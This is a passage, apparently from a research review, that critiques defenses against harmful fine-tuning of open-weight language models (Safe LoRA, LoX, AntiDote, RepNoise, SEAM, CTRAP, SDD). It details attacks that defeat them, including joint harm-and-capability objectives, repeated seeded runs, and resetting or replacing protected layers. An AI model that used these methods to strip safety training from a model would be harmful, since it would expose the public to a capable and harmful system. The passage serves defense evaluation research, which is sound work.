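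These experiments probably understate what an informed attacker could do with the free part. Ponkshe and colleagues trained without restrictions and projected the result afterwards. An attacker who knows the subspace can apply the restriction during training, so that the optimizer searches for a harmful solution within the free part.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. It compares the main directions of the update from safety training with those of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when safety was trained with LoRA, and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. Both findings could be right, because this paper compares safety training with the model's existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with updates from later fine-tuning.

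Keeping safety in a separate subspace helps preserve capability during safety training, but it does not by itself make safety hard to remove. If safety is a small addition that hardly interacts with the rest of the model, an attacker can remove it without damaging the model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* calls its method a plug-and-play safety patch, and such a patch may be as easy to remove as it is to add.

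### Who enforces a projection

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a projection to apply after fine-tuning. For each layer, they subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version, which gives an alignment matrix $V$. They project the finished LoRA update onto the directions of $V$ and measure how similar the result is to the original. If the similarity is below a threshold, they keep only the projected version:

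$$\Delta W \leftarrow \hat{C}\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

This projection keeps the part of the update inside the alignment directions and discards the rest, unlike the one Ponkshe and colleagues used on mixed data. It needed to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama-2 model had a harmfulness rating of 1.18 out of 5, where 1 is the safest.

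If $V$ is square and has full rank, the formula makes $\hat{C}$ the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. The attention matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, so the measured effect must come from a $V$ of lower rank or from numerical errors in inverting $V^{\top}V$.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster substitute, $C=VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. It gave a lower harmfulness rating (1.055) and a higher conversation score (6.34 out of 10, up from 5.96). But $C$ is not a projection, because it also rescales the update. Its average scaling factor over 4,096 output directions is $\|V\|_F/4{,}096$, so unless $V$ is very large, it shrinks most of the update to almost nothing. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by nearly deleting the fine-tuning in the layers it selects. A simple control would be to delete the fine-tuning entirely in those layers,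 which would show how much the alignment directions contribute.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to four models and tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. For Qwen-2, it built $V$ once from the base model and once from a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections were the same. Both versions of $V$ may capture safety, or the exact directions may matter little.

Other methods restrict the update during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a constrained problem, in which the model should improve at the user's task without changing its behavior on harmful prompts. Like Safe LoRA, it works only if whoever runs the training applies it. The projection isn't part of the weights, so an attacker who downloads them can fine-tune without it.

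In a fine-tuning service, the provider can apply the projection and the user cannot remove it, so a defense-aware test would search for harmful training data whose effect survives the projection. Hsu and colleagues' 100 harmful examples followed an earlier attack and were not chosen to survive it, so their failure is little evidence about data that is. Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment directions also amplify harmful updates, which gives some reason to think such data exist.

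A provider must also consider attacks from other phases of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defenses across phases and found that a defense for one phase rarely generalized to attacks from another.

### Strengthening directions before release

*LoX* (2025) changes the weights before release, so an attacker can't simply leave the defense out. Let $D$ be the change that safety training made to the base weights $W_0$. Like any matrix, $D$ is a sum of simple components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the component's strength and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. LoX multiplies the $k$ strongest components by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the others as they are:

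$$W = W_0+(1+\alpha)\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}+\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The developer chooses the smallest $k$ whose components are enough to restore the model's safety on their own.

To erase one of these components, an attacker must now move the weights by $(1+\alpha)\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i$, which is twice as far at $\alpha=1$. But the attacker may not have to erase anything, because training can add a new component in other directions whose effect on the answers outweighs the strengthened one, much as $W_2$ compensated for the blocked change to $W_1$.

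An evaluator can test this by attacking the model twice, once freely and once without letting the weights move along the $k$ strengthened directions. If the restricted attack succeeds about as quickly as an ordinary attack on the undefended control, LoX has protected directions that the attacker doesn't need. If the restricted attack fails and the free attack takes longer than on the control, the directions matter and LoX has slowed the attack somewhat. *LoX* describes its method as a general defense that makes no assumptions about how someone fine-tunes the model, so both attacks are fair tests of its claim.

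Many developers publish the base model alongside the safety-trained version. An attacker can start from the base model, which has no strengthened safety directions to undo. This takes more work because the base model has not learned to follow instructions, but the attack budget should cover this option.

AntiDote addresses low-rank attacks by imitating them. In Zloczower and colleagues' description, a hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) generates the most damaging LoRA additions it can find, and the defended model learns to stay safe in spite of them. In outline, the training problem is

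$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R\big(\theta+B_\phi A_\phi\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the hypernetwork's own weights and $R$ penalizes harmful behavior after the addition.

TAR simulated only full fine-tuning, and LoRA broke it. AntiDote simulated LoRA attacks, so one obvious test is to attack it with full fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the set of rank-8 updates has only 65,472 dimensions, about 0.4% of those available to full fine-tuning. An attacker could also train several LoRA additions in succession and merge each into the weights, since their sum can have a much higher rank than any one of them.

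Moving beyond low-rank updates helps only if AntiDote blocks low-rank attacks, which is uncertain. The hypernetwork has to learn to generate harmful additions, whereas a real attacker's optimizer can follow the released model's gradients for thousands of steps and may find low-rank additions that the hypernetwork never produced. An evaluator should therefore start with ordinary LoRA training and add full fine-tuning if that fails.

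Zloczower and colleagues argue that training for harmfulness and capability together should also defeat LoX and AntiDote, because both control only a limited set of changes. This remains a prediction, since neither was among the six defenses they attacked.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise leaves all directions open and tries to ensure that the attacker finds nothing useful there. In Rosati and colleagues' notation, its loss is

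$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

This is the removal template with its parts filled in. The stability term is the prediction error on harmless answers, and the noise term is how far the model's hidden states on harmful text are from random noise. The ascent term is the prediction error on harmful answers, measured at every layer by predicting the answer from that layer's hidden states. Training raises this error.

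The defense needs both of its unusual terms, noise and ascent. Without the noise term, it held against a weak attack, but the harmfulness score rose to 0.71 under a strong one. Without the ascent term, the score was 0.77 even under the weak attack, worse than the undefended model's 0.47.

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with information theory. If a layer's hidden states carry no information about a harmful input, later layers cannot use them to produce the right continuation. This is correct for the released weights, but the attacker changes the weights, and the amount of information in the hidden states doesn't determine how hard that information is to restore. For example, if a developer set one early matrix to zero, no information about the input would get past it, but restoring that matrix would bring back all the model's abilities because the other layers would be unchanged.

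In the first tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score after six different attacks was between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defense, and between 0.08 and 0.13 with RepNoise. The score on MMLU barely changed. RepNoise's training used the same harmful examples as these attacks, but the defense also worked when the attack used other examples from BeaverTails, including kinds of harm that the developers had left out of that training.

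Changing the source of the data was much more damaging. An attack with 100 examples from BeaverTails scored only 0.06, while the same attack with answers to 100 HEx-PHI questions scored 0.74. When Rosati and colleagues trained the defense further on 230 other HEx-PHI examples, the second attack's score fell to 0.01. RepNoise depended on the defender having data similar to the attacker's. An attacker can choose the data freely, so this may be the easiest of RepNoise's assumptions to violate.

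### Where the protection sits

To find out which layers matter, Rosati and colleagues prevented some of them from changing while they trained the defense. They then attacked the whole model as before:

| Layers that the defender froze | Harmfulness after a weak attack | After an attack with ten times the data | After an attack with larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
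| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RepNoise fails completely if it can't change the early layers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a good defense must be deep, which fits most of the table. But depth doesn't explain why freezing only the last layer weakened the defense much more than freezing layers 20 to 31. Each row seems to come from a single trained defense, so the difference may be due to chance.

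Their measurements of the hidden states fit the information-removal explanation less well. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless texts using the model's hidden states, which tests whether the model can recognize harmful text but not whether it can write it. On the version of RepNoise behind the main results, the classifier's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version, with a different weighting of the loss terms, removed more of this information but gave less protection, and the strongest attack on it reached a score of 0.65.

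Some of the low scores also came from broken models. At two learning rates where the undefended model stayed fluent and became harmful, the RepNoise model scored zero because it produced nonsense. Rosati and colleagues report that very low scores on other models often had the same cause. Like TAR, RepNoise sometimes prevents harmful answers by breaking the model, so an evaluator needs to read the answers or measure capability before counting a zero as a success for anchoring.

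### Stronger attacks and other seeds

Rosati and colleagues looked for attacks that would defeat their own defense and found several. Raising the learning rate above the range in their main tests brought the score to 0.74. A second pass over the data also worked if the learning rate was at the top of that range or higher. Much higher rates damaged the model's ability to write, so the attacker had only a limited range of useful learning rates.

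They also tried a form of benign warm-up, training the model on one of five harmless tasks before a weak attack. Without the warm-up, this attack had left RepNoise with a score of 0.08. The score was no higher after four of the tasks but reached 0.27 after the fifth, which used news texts. In another experiment, they fine-tuned only on a large set of ordinary instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness rose from 1.16 to 2.13 for RepNoise and from 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended model. They count this as a success because the result was still far from very harmful, but the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one.

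The main results used a single random seed. In a separate comparison, the strongest attack scored 0.11 with that seed and 0.75 and 0.77 with two others. The accompanying text contradicts the last figure, describing the defense with that seed as having resisted the attack well. The defense was similarly sensitive to its training settings. Doubling the learning rate used to train the defense raised the same attack's score from 0.12 to 0.74.

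A developer can reasonably train many versions and release the best one, since only one has to work. But the attacker can then make many attempts against that version. Qi and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the released RepNoise model. The original attack code didn't shuffle the training examples, so every run gave the same result. They turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model. Switching to a standard training program made the attack succeed more consistently.

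The additional attempts take little time. Rosati and colleagues report average times of 26 minutes for their larger attack and almost two hours for training the defense, so five attacks would take little longer than training the defense once.

### Resetting, perturbing or replacing layers

If the protection is mainly in the early layers, an attacker could try to destroy it there before training. Rosati and colleagues assumed an attacker who only fine-tunes, and didn't test resetting or disturbing the noised layers. Qi and colleagues deliberately kept to the same limits. The predictions below are therefore untested. A successful attack of this kind would show that RepNoise is unsafe for open release, but wouldn't refute its narrower claim about attackers who only fine-tune.

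The crudest method is to replace the early layers with random weights. This removes the noise along with everything else those layers had learned. In Llama-2-7B, ten layers contain about two billion weights, and a few thousand harmful examples are too few to retrain them to process language. The attack would probably fail the joint success condition unless the attacker could also do a great deal of general training.

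Such a failure could be mistaken for a success. As a control, Rosati and colleagues attacked a model with entirely random weights. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the undefended Llama model under any attack in that comparison, because it had learned to imitate harmful text, even though it had no useful knowledge.

Adding a small amount of random noise to the weights would be gentler. For noise of size $\sigma$, with an independent random value $\epsilon$ of variance one for each weight, the average capability loss is approximately

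$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_c(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] \approx \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_c)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H_c)$ adds up the curvature of the capability loss over all the weights. In a well-trained model this sum should normally be positive, so doubling the noise roughly quadruples the damage. The attacker would gain only if RepNoise depends on finely balanced weights that the noise upsets sooner than it upsets general ability. RepNoise's sensitivity to seeds and settings makes this plausible, but that sensitivity appeared when the developers trained the defense, and the finished weights may be more stable.

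To test this idea, an evaluator would add the same noise to the defended model and the undefended control, measure both losses, and then run the same attack on each. RepNoise's protection was fragile if the noise makes only the defended model easier to attack, but if it makes both models easier to attack, the evaluator has learned nothing about RepNoise.

Replacing layers with copies from the undefended control preserves more capability than resetting them. The evaluator can copy the control's early layers into the defended model in one test and its late layers in another. If the early layers contain the protection, only copying those should make the model much easier to attack. This is mainly a diagnostic, because an attacker who has the undefended model doesn't need to attack the defended one. It becomes a realistic attack when the developer has published a close relative of the defended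 model, such as its base version. Layers from a more distant relative may not work well with the defended model's remaining layers.

An attacker with no other model could train only some of the layers, which doesn't require damaging the weights first. Training layers 0 to 10 in one run and layers 20 to 31 in another would show whether repairing the early layers is enough, or whether the later layers can learn to work around them.

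## Training for harmfulness and capability together

Self-destruction defenses leave every layer and direction open to the attacker and rely on harmful training to ruin the model's general capability. An attacker who minimizes only harmful loss won't detect this damage, because that loss doesn't measure capability. Adding a capability loss to the attack's objective makes the damage detectable during training. Whether the attacker needs this second loss depends on how well the defense works, and the three published self-destruction defenses vary considerably in effectiveness.

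### SEAM: opposing the two gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute two gradients at the model's current weights: $g_h$ on harmful examples and $g_c$ on ordinary instructions. SEAM's coupling loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)=\cos(g_h,g_c)=\frac{g_h\cdot g_c}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Minimizing it pushes the gradients apart, until a step that lowers harmful loss raises capability loss.

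To minimize the cosine, the developer must know how each gradient changes as the weights move. The exact answer involves a table of second derivatives, $H$, with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute. SEAM needs only the product of $H$ with certain directions $v$, and it estimates this by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

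Even with this shortcut, the coupling loss roughly triples the training time.

A short attack might end before it seriously damages the model. SEAM therefore adds a term that raises harmful loss in the released model, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage. A third term trains the model to refuse, so SEAM combines self-destruction with some anchoring.

Wang and colleagues attacked a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. At each rate, the model was less harmful after the attack than every other defended model in the comparison. At the highest rate, its average score on four general benchmarks fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing. When they left out the coupling loss, the attacks hardly affected capability, so the coupling causes the self-destruction.

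Attacks with low learning rates are more of a problem for SEAM than attacks with high ones. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven of BeaverTails' fourteen categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score reached 11.7% while capability stayed at 49.7%. At the next rate up, harmfulness was only 1.5%, and at the highest it was zero because the model no longer worked. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% and capability exceeds 30%. By that rule, the attack at the lowest rate narrowly succeeded. Under the same attack, the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1%.

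### CTRAP: collapse after a simulated step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, chose a particular way for the model to break. After harmful training, it should answer everything with the same word, "error". Each update of the defense works as follows:

1. The developer computes the gradient of the harmful loss and takes one simulated step of size $\alpha$ along it, which gives $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$.
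2. At $\theta'$, the developer measures how far the model is from collapse on ordinary conversations.
3. The developer changes the released weights $\theta$ so that the model is closer to collapse at $\theta'$ but still behaves normally at $\theta$.

The measure in the second step is the prediction error for the error token $e$ at every position of an ordinary answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta')=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(e\mid x,y_{<t};\theta')$$

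This loss is low when the model predicts "error" regardless of the preceding text. In one published example, the attacked model begins a normal sentence and then repeats "error" for the rest of its answer.

CTRAP gave strong protection when Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma2-9B with purely harmful data, but the protection began to weaken with more examples. With 100 to 300 examples, about 2.5% of the CTRAP model's answers were harmful. The share rose to 7.2% at 400 examples and 11.3% at 500, the most they tried, compared with 65.5% for a model with ordinary safety training.

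CTRAP's effectiveness also depends on the size of the simulated step. At the default size, 2.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 12.2% for a step ten times smaller and 10.5% for one ten times larger.

Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap was triggered. But by their own formula, the loss should fall as the model collapses. They may have plotted something else, such as the ordinary prediction error on conversations. The repeated "error" in the published answer is clearer evidence of collapse, though a single answer cannot show how often it happens.

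### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with high-quality but irrelevant answers, without simulating an attack or comparing gradients. For example, the model might respond to a request for help with a crime with a well-written paragraph about gardening. An attacker who wants harmful answers has to undo this training, and the researchers expect that to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. They report a significant drop in capability after malicious fine-tuning.

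Harmful fine-tuning is much less closely tied to capability loss in SDD than in SEAM. It teaches an SDD model to answer the question the user asked, which ordinary instruction following also requires. It isn't obvious why learning this should make the model worse at everything else.

The outside evidence suggests that it often doesn't. As described earlier, Zloczower and colleagues broke SDD on all three models with the fixed attack from the SDD paper, and capability hardly changed. An attacker who knew nothing about SDD would have ended up with a harmful model that was still capable.

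### What the joint objective changes

Where a trap does work, the attacker can replace harmful loss with a joint objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much capability counts. A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to see what this does. Let

$$\mathcal{L}_h=(x+y-2)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_c=4x^2$$

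The developer releases the model at $(0,0)$, where harmful loss is 4 and capability loss is 0. Harmful loss is zero everywhere on the line $x+y=2$. Capability loss rises only when $x$ moves away from zero.

The gradient of harmful loss has equal $x$ and $y$ components, so an attacker who minimizes this loss alone changes $x$ and $y$ equally and ends at $(1,1)$. Harmful loss is zero there, but capability loss is 4, so the attacker has fallen into the trap. Both losses are zero at $(0,2)$, which is also on the line, and training on the joint objective finds this point for any positive $\lambda$.

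At $(0,0)$ the gradient of capability loss is zero, so the joint attack begins in the same direction as the harm-only attack. The capability term starts to push $x$ back toward zero only once $x$ has grown. With $\lambda=1$ and very small steps, $x$ rises to about 0.27, where capability loss is 0.30, and then returns to zero while $y$ continues to 2. An evaluator who sees capability dip early in a joint attack should therefore let the run continue before concluding that the trap has worked.

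The same detail makes the attack hard to anticipate with a one-step simulation like CTRAP's. If the released model is already well trained on ordinary tasks, the capability gradient is small, so even if a developer simulates the joint objective, the first step is much like a step of training for harmfulness alone. The two attacks differ clearly only in later steps, so the developer would have to simulate several.

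Alternating between harmful training and capability training can also work in this example. From $(1,1)$, training on capability alone leads to $(0,1)$, where harmful loss is 1. A second harmful phase leads to $(0.5,1.5)$, and a second capability phase leads to $(0,1.5)$. Each round halves the remaining distance to $(0,2)$. A real model may be harder to repair. Wang and colleagues report that a SEAM model is extremely hard to restore once an attack has destroyed it. This would favor an attacker who protects capability from the beginning over one who tries to recover it at the end.

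### When there is no way around

The joint objective can find a harmful and capable model only if one exists within reach. Suppose the model has a single weight and

$$\mathcal{L}_h=(x-1)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_c=4x^2$$

Harmful loss is zero only at $x=1$, and capability loss only at $x=0$. The joint objective has its minimum at

$$x=\frac{1}{1+4\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, this gives $x=0.2$, a harmful loss of 0.64 and a capability loss of 0.16. The model has become a little more harmful and a little less capable. Other values of $\lambda$ lower one loss but raise the other, and none brings both to zero.

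Whether a compromise counts as a successful attack depends on the thresholds. If both losses must end at or below 0.25, the harmful loss requires $x\ge0.5$ and the capability loss requires $x\le0.25$, so no attack can succeed. If both thresholds are 0.5, the attack with $\lambda=1$ still fails, but an attack with $\lambda=0.55$ ends at about $x=0.31$ and meets both thresholds. Testing only one value of $\lambda$ can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

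Real models have billions of weights, which makes it likely that some direction lowers both losses. The argument can be made exact for a small step. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two gradients, and let the attacker move against the sum of the gradients after scaling each to length one. Per unit of distance, harmful loss then falls by

$$\|g_h\|\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

and capability loss falls by the same fraction of its own steepest rate. At $c=-0.9$ the fraction is about 22%, and at $c=-0.99$ it is still 7%. Only at exactly −1 does no such direction exist. In that case, the joint gradient points along the harmful gradient or directly against it, and adding capability loss merely slows the attack or reverses it.

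SEAM minimizes the cosine between the harmful and capability gradients. The closer the cosine gets to −1, the less room an attack has to train for harmfulness and capability together. Wang and colleagues published plots in which the two gradients of a SEAM model point in opposing directions, but the plots show only two components of the gradients for one weight matrix. An evaluator could estimate how much room remains by tracking the cosine over all the weights during an attack. Tracking the size of the capability gradient would also help, because the cosine ignores length. If that gradient is tiny, a harmful update does little immediate damage to capability even when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

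In the attack, $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures prediction error only on the ordinary examples the attacker collected. If the trap damages the model's mathematical ability and those examples contain only casual conversation, $\mathcal{L}_c$ doesn't measure the damage, so the optimizer has no signal to avoid it. An evaluator should therefore measure capability on tasks those examples don't cover.

### Mixed data is already a joint objective

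The average loss on mixed data shows why users of a fine-tuning service can mount a joint attack without writing their own loss. If a share $p$ of the data is harmful, it is

$$p\,\mathcal{L}_h+(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_c=p\left[\mathcal{L}_h+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathcal{L}_c\right]$$

so mixing has the same effect as choosing $\lambda=(1-p)/p$. Equal amounts of each give $\lambda=1$, and 20% harmful data gives $\lambda=4$. The developers of SEAM and CTRAP both tested mixtures, and so tested a form of joint attack even where they didn't describe it that way.

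Wang and colleagues list theirs among SEAM's "adaptive attacks". They mixed harmful examples into a public set of ordinary instructions:

| Harmful share of the data | Harmfulness, undefended | Capability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.2% | 4.0% | 51.5% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 53.2% | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 76.6% | 51.5% | 9.5% | 50.8% |

This is a good result for SEAM, since the same attack was strong enough to make the undefended control thoroughly harmful. But SEAM's capability hardly changed, so its trap was not triggered. The model most likely stayed safe because of the terms that raise harmful loss and train refusals. Those terms make SEAM an anchoring defense in this experiment, and anchoring defenses have tended to fail under longer training. At 20% harmful data, the score was already within half a point of the level that Wang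 and colleagues treat as compromised.

They also report that SEAM withstood an attack with a joint objective, which added a penalty for getting worse at ordinary tasks, and another attack that randomly perturbed the gradient. In their limitations, they still call for further research on attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving capability. This is reasonable, because testing one value of $\lambda$ and one budget cannot establish whether such an attack can get around SEAM.

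CTRAP's experiments mixed 5 to 25% harmful examples into a sentence sentiment classification task. On Gemma2-9B, at most 3.3% of the CTRAP model's answers were harmful, compared with up to 28.4% after ordinary safety training. But sentiment classification uses very little of a model's capability, so this mixture would give the optimizer little signal of a collapse in conversational ability. CTRAP's advantage over other defenses also varied. On Llama-2-7B, an average of 3.6% of answers were harmful with CTRAP and 3.1% with Booster, which contains no trap. The paper's main experiments include no attack built around the collapse mechanism.

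### SIDESTEPPER

SIDESTEPPER, the untuned joint attack, is the focus of the May 2026 version of *One Step to the Side* by Zloczower and colleagues. It trains on equal amounts of harmful and ordinary data with $\lambda=1$. Against six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), it raised the share of harmful answers by 0.200 to 0.738, while capability stayed mostly stable.

The result is impressively broad, but only two of the six defenses tested, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction defenses. The six did not include SEAM, which is the most demanding test for a joint objective because it opposes the gradients directly.

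On Qwen3-8B, the average rise for VAA was 0.239 with a standard deviation of 0.285. The three runs differed so widely that the average is a poor estimate of a typical run. Given this mean and spread, at least one run must have had a rise of 0.40 or higher, and at least one a rise of 0.07 or lower. An attacker who can try again cares about the best run, so the result isn't good evidence for VAA either.

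### Looking for the harm-only control

Showing that the joint objective defeated these defenses requires a comparison with an attack that trains on the harmful loss alone. SIDESTEPPER's main results don't include this comparison, because they measure each increase relative to the defended model before the attack.

An appendix does report other attacks on the same defenses, namely the fixed attacks from the defenses' own papers. They make a poor control, as their data shows:

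| Defense | Harmful share of the data in the fixed attack | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 10% | 9 | +0.020 to +0.075 |
| Vaccine | 10% | 9 | −0.002 to +0.636 |
| Booster | 10% | 9 | +0.102 to +0.340 |
| VAA | 10% | 9 | +0.439 to +0.684 |
| SAM-unlearning | 100% | 0 | +0.675 |
| SDD | 100% | 0 | +0.570 to +0.785 |

Four of the six fixed attacks consist mostly of ordinary examples and give capability nine times as much weight as harm. The other two train on harmful loss alone, and they did more damage than most of these four. If adding capability to the objective were what breaks defenses, they should have done less. But the comparison doesn't prove that adding capability weakens an attack, because the defenses and training methods also differ from row to row.

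The fixed attack used for CTRAP raised harmful answers by no more than 0.075 on any model, while SIDESTEPPER's smallest rise for any defense was 0.200. Greater exposure to harmful examples could easily explain this difference, even if the capability term contributed nothing. The fixed attack used 500 examples, about 50 of them harmful. Counting repeated passes, the model saw a harmful example about 1,000 times in that attack and 30,000 times in SIDESTEPPER. CTRAP's own tests had also shown harmful answers beginning to rise between 300 and 500 harmful examples.

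In two cases, a fixed attack that the defense's developers had anticipated did at least as well as SIDESTEPPER, which was meant to get around the defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed attack that trained on harmful loss alone raised harmful answers by 0.785 against SDD, more than SIDESTEPPER did against any defense on any model. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed attack against VAA raised them by 0.439 with little variation between runs, while SIDESTEPPER raised them by 0.239 with erratic results.

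Zloczower and colleagues also compared the two objectives more directly, but only for Vaccine on Qwen3-8B. The joint objective ended with a harmful loss 0.19 lower, a modest gain equivalent to about 21% more probability for each token of a harmful answer. This gain is odd because an attack that minimizes only harmful loss should eventually reach a value at least as low on its training data. The harm-only run may not have finished, or it may have begun to memorize its examples. Vaccine also has no trap, so this comparison can't show whether the capability term helps reveal one.

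### What changed in the later version

The later version, *A Few Steps Further*, no longer relies on SIDESTEPPER. Zloczower and colleagues attacked the same six defenses with harmful data alone, varying only the training duration and learning rate, and the models still became more harmful in all 72 defended runs.

They also improved the comparison by giving every defended model an undefended control that went through the same attack. For SAM-unlearning, they trained the models to forget harmful answers instead of hazardous biology, so the defense now matches the test. They also replaced the yes-or-no classifier that judged the answers with StrongREJECT, so the scores in the two versions are not comparable.

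On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models, including those defended with CTRAP and SDD, ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended with 0.528. Adding a capability term could hardly have made the defended models more harmful, since they had almost no protection left to remove.

Plain harmful training therefore restores harmful behavior despite these defenses if it lasts long enough, contrary to the claim that attackers need a joint objective. This is a more serious problem for the developers than SIDESTEPPER, because their defenses fail against the attack they were designed to stop. They could have responded to SIDESTEPPER by adding it to the next version's training.

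A weaker claim survives. The joint objective may still be what keeps some models useful after the attack, and here the results under harm-only training vary:

| Defended model, highest learning rate | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
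| VAA, Qwen3-8B | not reported | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |

Harmful training made the Vaccine-defended model more capable, so the attacker did not need to protect capability. The CTRAP-defended Zephyr model lost some capability but did not come close to collapsing, even though its harmfulness rose to 0.521. The undefended Zephyr model had a capability score of 0.664 before any attack, and installing CTRAP reduced capability more than the attack later did.

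Qwen3-8B defended with VAA is the only model in the table that ended up close to guessing. A joint objective might have prevented this, but SIDESTEPPER's results for this combination were so scattered that we can't tell from the earlier version whether it would have. VAA is an anchoring defense and was not designed to cause self-destruction, yet it produced the clearest case of it in these experiments.

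All these runs used a single random seed, and the capability score comes from only 600 questions. VAA's collapse on Qwen3-8B is still large enough to take seriously, and Zloczower and colleagues saw capability fall at every learning rate. CTRAP's loss of 0.073 on Zephyr is less certain.

### A matched test

To find out whether a joint objective gets around a trap, an evaluator needs four attacks: harm-only and joint, each on the defended model and on the undefended control. The control matters because ordinary examples help to preserve capability in any model. Let $C(m,a)$ be the capability of model $m$ when attack $a$ has brought it to some fixed level of harmfulness. The benefit that is specific to the defense is

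$$B=\big[C(\text{def},\text{joint})-C(\text{def},\text{harm})\big]-\big[C(\text{undef},\text{joint})-C(\text{undef},\text{harm})\big]$$

Suppose the defended model's capability is 0.50 after the joint attack and 0.30 after the harm-only attack, while the control's is 0.50 and 0.48. Then $B=0.18$, which means the trap damaged the model's capability and the joint objective avoided most of that damage. If the defended model also keeps a capability of 0.48 under the harm-only attack, $B$ is zero because there was no working trap to avoid. If neither attack makes the defended model harmful, $B$ is undefined, and the evaluator should look for an anchoring effect like the one in SEAM's mixed-data test.

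The attacks must also be comparable in length. A joint attack that uses the same harmful examples as a harm-only attack, plus an equal number of ordinary ones, takes twice as many steps. The evaluator should therefore run two harm-only attacks, one that matches the joint attack's exposure to harmful data and one that matches its total number of steps. The evaluator should also try several values of $\lambda$, for the reason given in the one-weight example.

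SEAM would be the best subject for such a test, because its developers have already shown that the coupling loss causes the collapse. An evaluator could train one version with the coupling loss and one without, then attack both with the harm-only objective and the joint objective. If the harm-only attack ruins only the coupled version, but the joint attack leaves both versions equally harmful and equally capable, then the coupling works only against attackers who ignore capability. If the coupled version still collapses or stays safe under long joint attacks at several values of $\lambda$, the evidence for SEAM will be much stronger than the current evidence for any self-destruction defense.

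## Undoing defenses that slow the optimizer

A joint objective helps an attacker only if the optimizer can reach the weights the objective favors. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues propose and then attack SpecDef, a defense meant to make those weights unreachable by making training unstable. They call this approach convergence-rate control because it changes how many steps training needs without changing the model's knowledge or answers.

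### Why high curvature forces small steps

A loss with two weights shows the principle:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10{,}000\,x^2+y^2\right)$$

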